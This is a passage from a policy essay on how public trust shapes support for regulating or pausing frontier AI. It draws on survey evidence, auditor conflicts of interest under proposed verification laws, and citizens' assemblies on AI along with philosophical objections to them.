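The model fits AI less well in two respects. First, in the model, a bribe of 1/2 keeps out the least productive businesses, and every uncivic business does the same harm. In AI, the company best able to win official favour might also have the most dangerous system, so a corrupt regulator could stop its weaker competitors and let that system through. Second, officials in the model take bribes but never commit the worse abuse of using their power to punish a critic, which a federal judge found the Pentagon did to Anthropic. The model therefore leaves out a reason to oppose regulation for voters who mainly fear abuse of power.

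### Newer surveys and experiments

The largest recent study found no significant link between general support for regulating AI and trust in either government or technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who thought AI was risky, or who knew more about it, were more likely to agree that "AI requires regulation".

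This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2023 survey. Almost anyone can agree that AI requires regulation, including people who work at AI companies or think the companies should write the rules. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing AI down or banning some of it, which is harder to support while trusting the companies that build it.

Trust mattered more when Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should make the rules. They showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. They varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. Safety had the largest effect: people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international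 scope each made a difference of roughly 3 points.

People with high trust in their government preferred government rules more strongly than people with low trust. People with high trust in technology companies had only a slight preference for government rules. So trust may affect who people want to regulate AI more than whether they want it regulated.

The random design does not cover trust, because researchers cannot assign people to trust their government. The OECD finds that people with little formal education tend to trust public institutions less. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, well-educated, well-paid professionals preferred government rules more strongly. Some of the apparent effect of trust may therefore be an effect of education or class.

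In a comparison of six countries, support for regulating AI tended to be higher where trust in the government was lower, a pattern similar to the one in *Regulation and Distrust*. Support was among the highest in Britain and the United States, where Ipsos had found very low trust in the government to regulate AI. It was lowest in India and South Africa, where 65% and 55% trusted their government to do so. Germany and Brazil were in between on both measures. Six countries are too few to prove much, and Indians may simply expect more from AI. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people must trust their government before they will want AI regulated.

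Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a 2023 German telephone survey of 1,506 people. They found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned AI rules were adequate. The survey did not measure trust in institutions directly, but it suggests that people judge particular rules as well as the institutions behind them.

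Researchers can change how risky or useful AI seems more easily than they can change trust. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI. This is causal evidence, but it concerns the environment and not catastrophic risk. It supports one half of the calming effect of trust, that people want less regulation when AI seems more benign, but it does not show that trust makes AI seem benign.

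Suspicion of the AI industry is widespread. In a Verasight poll, 43% of respondents thought the regulations AI companies have proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. An AI company that endorses a safety bill might therefore make some voters trust the bill less.

### Trust and personal costs

The political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that trust in government matters most when a policy requires people to give something up. Americans who distrusted the government were less willing to pay for programmes that mainly helped others, such as welfare. Distrust made much less difference to their support for programmes like Social Security, from which nearly everyone expects to benefit.

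A small calculation shows why this makes sense for an AI pause. Let *q* be a person's estimate of the chance that the pause would work, *H* the harm it would spare them if it did, *c* what it would cost them, and *m* the harm they expect from officials misusing the power. The pause is worthwhile for them if

qH > c + m

If the pause costs someone nothing and they don't fear misuse, they should support it even if they think the government would probably bungle it, because any chance of success is enough. But suppose *H* is worth $1,000 to them. If costs and misuse add up to $10, they need only a 1% chance of success. If these add up to $400, they need a 40% chance, so it matters a great deal whether they think the government is competent. Distrust can also increase support by making AI seem more dangerous, which raises *H*.

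Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, argue that people can make ideological sacrifices as well as financial ones when they support a policy. Trust in government made a larger difference to support for government spending among conservatives, who have to go against their principles to support it, than among liberals, who tend to like it anyway. Rudolph found the reverse pattern for tax cuts in *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts*. Trust increased support only among liberals, because they were the ones making an ideological sacrifice.

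In later research, Tuxhorn and D'Attoma's *Trust in institutions* had people balance a simulated budget. Liberals and conservatives who trusted institutions made similar choices about tax increases and spending cuts. Macdonald, in *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid*, found that Americans who trusted the government were more supportive of foreign aid, which taxpayers fund and people abroad receive.

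If AI regulation works the same way, trust should matter most to conservatives who dislike government interference in business. They have more confidence in the government's handling of AI than they did under Biden. A Republican president might therefore win conservative support for a pause more easily than a Democrat would, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### What climate policy suggests about costly measures

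Governments have asked people to make sacrifices for climate policy for longer than for AI policy. Bullock and colleagues review several studies in which people who trusted their government were more supportive of environmental policies, even those with high taxes or burdensome rules. For example, Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues (2019) found that trust in politicians was associated with support for taxes on fossil fuels.

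Trust in industry had the opposite effect, as it did in the AI survey. People who trusted fuel companies were less supportive of regulating petrol supplies, according to Ekaterina Rhodes and colleagues (2017). Thomas Dietz and colleagues (2007) found that people who distrusted industry were more supportive of restricting fossil fuels.

In 2018, a planned increase in fuel taxes set off the Yellow Vest protests in France. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre (2022) later asked French people about a carbon tax whose revenue the government would return to every adult in equal shares. Most opposed it. They overestimated how much they would lose and doubted that the tax would help the environment. In the terms used above, they thought *c* was high and *q* was low. The government could calculate that most households would gain money, but this would do little to win their support if they didn't believe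 it.

The losses from an AI pause are harder to notice than those from a fuel tax. Drivers pay the tax every time they fill the tank, but after a halt to new training runs, a patient would never know which treatment the next model might have found. So where trust is low, support for a pause may fall less than support for a fuel tax.

Opponents of a pause could make these hidden losses visible, though, by campaigning on them. In an October poll by Navigator Research, half of Americans chose AI's potential for health and science as one of the two things about AI that made them most hopeful. An advert about a sick child waiting for a cure could make the loss seem personal. The government would then have to persuade people that the pause was necessary and temporary, which would be difficult for a government that few people trust.

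Existing AI polls provide little evidence on this because they rarely mention a personal loss. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most of the 1,741 registered voters surveyed in February 2026 chose rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. For voters, losing a national lead is different from losing a job or a tool they use every day. Frequent AI users have more to lose, and Navigator Research found that 62% of them wanted more regulation, as did 57% of people who love the technology. But more regulation would not necessarily take away their access to anything.

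In a better test, researchers would measure trust in a large sample, then describe a specific pause and randomly vary what it would cost each person. If the personal cost hypothesis is right, trusting and distrustful people should give similar answers when the pause costs them nothing, and their answers should diverge as the cost rises.

### When low trust should reduce support for a pause

Low trust in government is a good reason to oppose a pause that gives officials a lot of discretion, such as a suspension under the FRONTIER Act. Someone who expects the Secretary of Commerce to use that power against the President's critics should count that against the pause, and may reasonably prefer that no one have the power. Democrats have more reason to think this way in 2026 than they did in 2024, and Republicans have less.

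But the same person could support a pause that Congress wrote into law and that applied to every large developer, because it would leave officials less room for favouritism. A fixed end date would also reassure people who suspect that governments never give up a power once they have it.

Doubts about officials' competence can even be a reason to support a broader pause. Officials who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one will do badly at examining models one by one. Enforcing a halt to all large training runs takes less judgement, though it also stops more useful work. The civic officials in *Regulation and Distrust* refuse every business for the same reason. Officials would still have to find the training runs, so a distrustful voter might have more faith in a moratorium on new data centres, which is easier to check.

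Letting AI companies decide whether to pause requires trust, just as letting government decide does. Distrusting the companies, or believing that government is slightly less bad, is therefore no reason to oppose a pause. A voter who trusts neither has to consider which would do more damage if it were wrong and which would be easier to remove afterwards.

How much trust affects support should also depend on who bears the losses. If one developer has to delay a launch by six weeks, the developer and its investors bear almost all of the losses. A voter can support the order without losing much, even if they think it has only a small chance of preventing harm. If a government shut down every leading model overnight, millions of people would lose tools they rely on for work. They would be right to demand much stronger reasons to believe the shutdown was necessary, so low trust should reduce support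 a great deal.

Foreign governments also affect whether a pause would work. Across 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American who trusts Congress completely might still oppose a pause because they expect China to continue developing AI. A way to check what Chinese developers were doing might change that person's mind.

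## Independent experts, auditors and citizens' assemblies

Many people who distrust politicians would rather have independent experts oversee AI. In late summer 2025, 56% of 2,036 Americans trusted such experts to govern AI, compared with 50% for technology companies and 35% for the federal government, according to Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). Fathom had a stake in the result because it campaigns for private bodies to check AI models, and a California Assembly committee named it as the sponsor of a state bill on the subject. But independent experts also came first in Navigator's poll a year later.

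These polls leave out who would appoint the experts, who would pay them, and what would happen if a company ignored them. "Independent expert" could describe a professor on a public panel or an employee of a firm that OpenAI pays. Another option is a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to study a subject and make recommendations.

| Body | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can inspect | Can it stop a model? |
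|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The EU | What the Commission obtains for it | No, but it can send a formal alert |
| Verifier under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | Records, staff and systems | No, but it must report an imminent catastrophe |
| Verifier under California's SB 813 | A company that volunteers | The company | What the company agrees to show | No |
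| Citizens' assembly | A lottery, usually among volunteers | The organiser | Briefings and expert witnesses | No, it can only recommend |

The European Commission appoints up to 60 scientists to the EU's panel for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of the companies that develop general-purpose models, and no company pays them for this work. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do so. However, a Commission that wanted to avoid confrontation could choose cautious scientists, and many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to.

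### Private verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, would also create a market for two kinds of private inspectors, auditors and verifiers. An auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework. A verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough. For example, if a framework required only one day of testing, an auditor could truthfully report compliance, but a verifier should object.

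Only "very large" developers would need a verifier. These have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The process would work like this:

1. A firm that wants to be a verifier submits its proposed tests and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It gets a licence if the methods are adequate and it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires one of the licensed firms. It must give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that only its own employees use.
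3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. This makes it harder for the company to soften a finding before officials see it.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.

A verifier could warn the Secretary about an imminent catastrophe but could not itself suspend a model. It would also have to make a judgement that is only partly technical. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if they ensure that "a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody make a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance the country should accept in return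 for better medicine. Two honest verifiers could disagree about this, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

The bill gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the protection would also make it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

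Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would displace this requirement.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September, directs a state agency to set standards for verifiers by 2028 but doesn't require companies to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A company that expects a bad result can therefore avoid verification. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies will volunteer to earn a "trusted signal" and legal clarity. The legal benefit is modest, because a court can consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept its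 conclusion.

### What Enron taught about auditors

Private verifiers would have the same conflict of interest as financial auditors, whose clients choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron provided less than 2% of Andersen's American revenue. An AI verifier could depend much more on each client, because so few companies would need one. A firm with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

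Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors. The White House Accord has a similar committee of directors but no public inspectors.

The client still pays the auditor, though, and audits are often poor. In 2023 the public board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure probably overstates how common the problem is, because inspectors look for risky audits.

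SB 813 bars companies from making a verifier's fee depend on its findings. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has the same rule for auditors but leaves the details for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Such a rule helps, but a verifier with a fixed fee still wants the company to hire it again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better solution. Factories there had to hire their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

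Congress could do something similar by having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a registration fee. Checking the verifiers' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the smoke from a chimney again, because two teams may reasonably disagree about the risk from a model.

### How a citizens' assembly works

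Experts can't settle how much risk the public should accept, which is one reason to ask citizens. A citizens' assembly brings a random sample of people together for several days to learn about an issue, discuss it and write recommendations, which gives them more time to think than a phone poll does. A deliberative poll also brings a random sample together to learn and discuss, but participants take the same survey before and after so that organisers can see how their opinions change.

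The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. (EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne.) It had four stages:

1. **Selection.** The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses. 734 people completed a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing to attend. A lottery then chose 40, with the odds adjusted so that the group would resemble the population in characteristics such as age, sex and education.
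2. **Briefing.** A professor explained how AI works, two members of parliament discussed its regulation, and participants questioned the speakers.
3. **Discussion.** Small groups with facilitators identified eight groups of issues, and the assembly narrowed these to five.
4. **Recommendation.** The groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, edited them on a large screen and voted where it had to choose.

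The lottery was random only among volunteers, who were about 2.5% of the people invited. Volunteers were more likely to have a degree than other people who completed the questionnaire, and less likely to be on the political right. Adjusting the odds of selection can correct for education or politics, but the assembly still includes only people willing to spend two weekends talking about AI.

### Recent exercises on AI

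The Swiss assembly produced 20 proposals, including a new federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI practices, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. In an exit survey of 39 participants, people on average said they had become more favourable to AI. The report presents the proposals as a basis for further discussion and announced no change in policy.

The result is harder to interpret because the organiser could benefit from it. EPFL's AI Center ran the assembly and supplied its main speaker, and the assembly then called for lasting public funding of AI research at institutions including EPFL. Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no evidence that it steered them. But participants can judge whether a speaker seems fair much more easily than whether the organisers should have invited someone else.

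An assembly in Snohomish County, near Seattle, had closer ties to government. The county council supported it after journalists revealed how local officials were using ChatGPT. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, organisers sent 15,000 letters and chose 29 residents. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the residents met over three weekends in spring 2026 and received $500 each.

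The residents heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from the county employees they were writing rules for. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

A recommendation needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 passed. The residents recommended that humans always make final decisions, that staff disclose when AI helps to answer an email, and that the county set up an oversight board. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%, which is one vote short if all 29 residents voted.

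Some participants changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to "stop everything" but came to see that as "completely not an option". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived wanting the county to make the most of AI, began to give more weight to its social effects. These are only two people, and the assembly's instructions to advise on the county's own use of AI may have influenced what seemed possible. When Jessica Rhodes and others wanted to discuss the environmental impact of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the county's use of AI. The group wrote its own environmental recommendations, which the organisers eventually agreed to include as an appendix.

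The council had promised to respond to the assembly's recommendations. Before the assembly met, HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* said the council was expected to explain which ones it would adopt and why. Jared Mead, a council member, said the council probably couldn't adopt them all but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away (Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but public coverage has not shown it adopting any of the proposals.

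Deliberative polls can involve many more people. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents online, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks. During the discussions, they were more open to medical and financial uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies partnered on the project. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefing materials for balance, but the companies don't have to follow the results.

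Participants' views might also change for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as news about AI that week. A control group helps rule this out. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law that the same laboratory, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, held in October 2025. The lab compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with 340 people who did not take part. The Swiss survey had no control group.

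### Whether these exercises raise trust

People who take part in deliberative events often leave with more faith in democracy. In 2019 a deliberative poll called America in One Room brought more than 500 voters together for a long weekend, and the share who thought American democracy was working well rose from about 30% to 60%. Some of this gain may fade, because organisers usually measure such changes soon after an unusual and often enjoyable event.

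Such events can also lower participants' satisfaction with the state of democracy. At a similar event with 175 Pennsylvanians, Kyle Taylor of Pittsburgh became less satisfied after hearing directly from politicians (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This is one person's reaction, but better information can give people good reasons for distrust.

An assembly's effect on people who don't take part matters more, because almost nobody does. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) tested this effect in a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians. People were more supportive of the political system when a government adopted all of an assembly's recommendations than when politicians decided without an assembly. When the government rejected the recommendations, support was lower than if it had held no assembly. The respondents were reacting to descriptions, not to an assembly in their own town. Still, the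 finding suggests that the Snohomish council could reduce public support by rejecting an assembly's recommendations, and that the risk is greater for a national government that holds an assembly on AI to look responsive.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving citizens' assemblies the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. Organisers choose participants because they resemble the public. The participants then learn, argue and change their minds, so by the end they no longer think like the public. Other citizens would have to obey the result without having been through that process.

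Suppose an assembly of 100 people votes 70 to 30 for a three-year halt to training larger models. A translator who relies on AI opposes the halt. Members on both sides know more about AI than the translator, who cannot tell which side they would have joined after the same briefings and cannot vote any of the members out. Lafont thinks that the government owes citizens reasons they could accept, and that the assembly's vote cannot replace those reasons. Her objection also applies to rule by experts. She still supports using assemblies to inform public debate or challenge officials.

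The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defends assemblies in *Open Democracy* (2020), points out that elected legislatures also require deference, since most people never read the laws they obey. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of serving, while elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Lafont, because voters can remove legislators who make bad decisions.

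Another reply is to let the public have the final say. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In Oregon, small panels of voters have studied ballot measures and written short statements about them for the official voters' guide. A statement like this on AI could give voters the shortcut they lack, written by people with no obvious stake in the result. But the United States has no national referendums, so an assembly on federal AI law could only advise Congress and the public.

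James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, sees it as a way to find out what the public would think if everyone had time to consider an issue. He and his colleagues want more people to have that chance, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) asks whether automated discussions could spread the benefits beyond small groups. If they could, fewer citizens would have to rely on other people's deliberation. Organisers of an automated discussion about AI would have to take particular care that the software did not favour one side.

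In a later, more ambitious proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), Landemore argues that a citizens' assembly representing humanity's diversity and independent of AI companies and governments could slow frontier AI. Lafont's objection is hardest to answer here if the assembly's decisions are meant to be binding, because no world electorate exists to approve or overturn them. The assembly could still put pressure on governments without requiring anyone to defer to it.

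### Which links these bodies can repair

Verifiers could help most by improving the flow of information from companies to agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would regularly hear from outsiders who had seen a company's unreleased models. Neither California's reports nor voluntary testing guarantees this. But the Secretary could ignore a warning, and the public would see only a redacted version of the verifier's regular reports. Congress could require verifiers to send their most urgent warnings to its committees as well, so that legislators could ask the Secretary why nothing had been done.

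Citizens' assemblies are better suited to connecting voters with legislators. Poll results on pausing AI vary widely with the wording, so a member of Congress can't easily tell what constituents would accept once they understood the drawbacks. An assembly could find out what a varied group of constituents would accept, if its instructions allowed it to recommend a halt. It would help less with voters who think officials never listen, unless Congress acted on the assembly's recommendations or at least explained why it had not.

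Citizens' assemblies and independent verifiers could also work together. An assembly could advise Congress on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, a judgement the FRONTIER Act would leave largely to private firms. Congress could write a limit into law, and verifiers could check whether a model exceeded it. If one did, an official would still need the legal power to stop it and the willingness to use that power even if the company objected.
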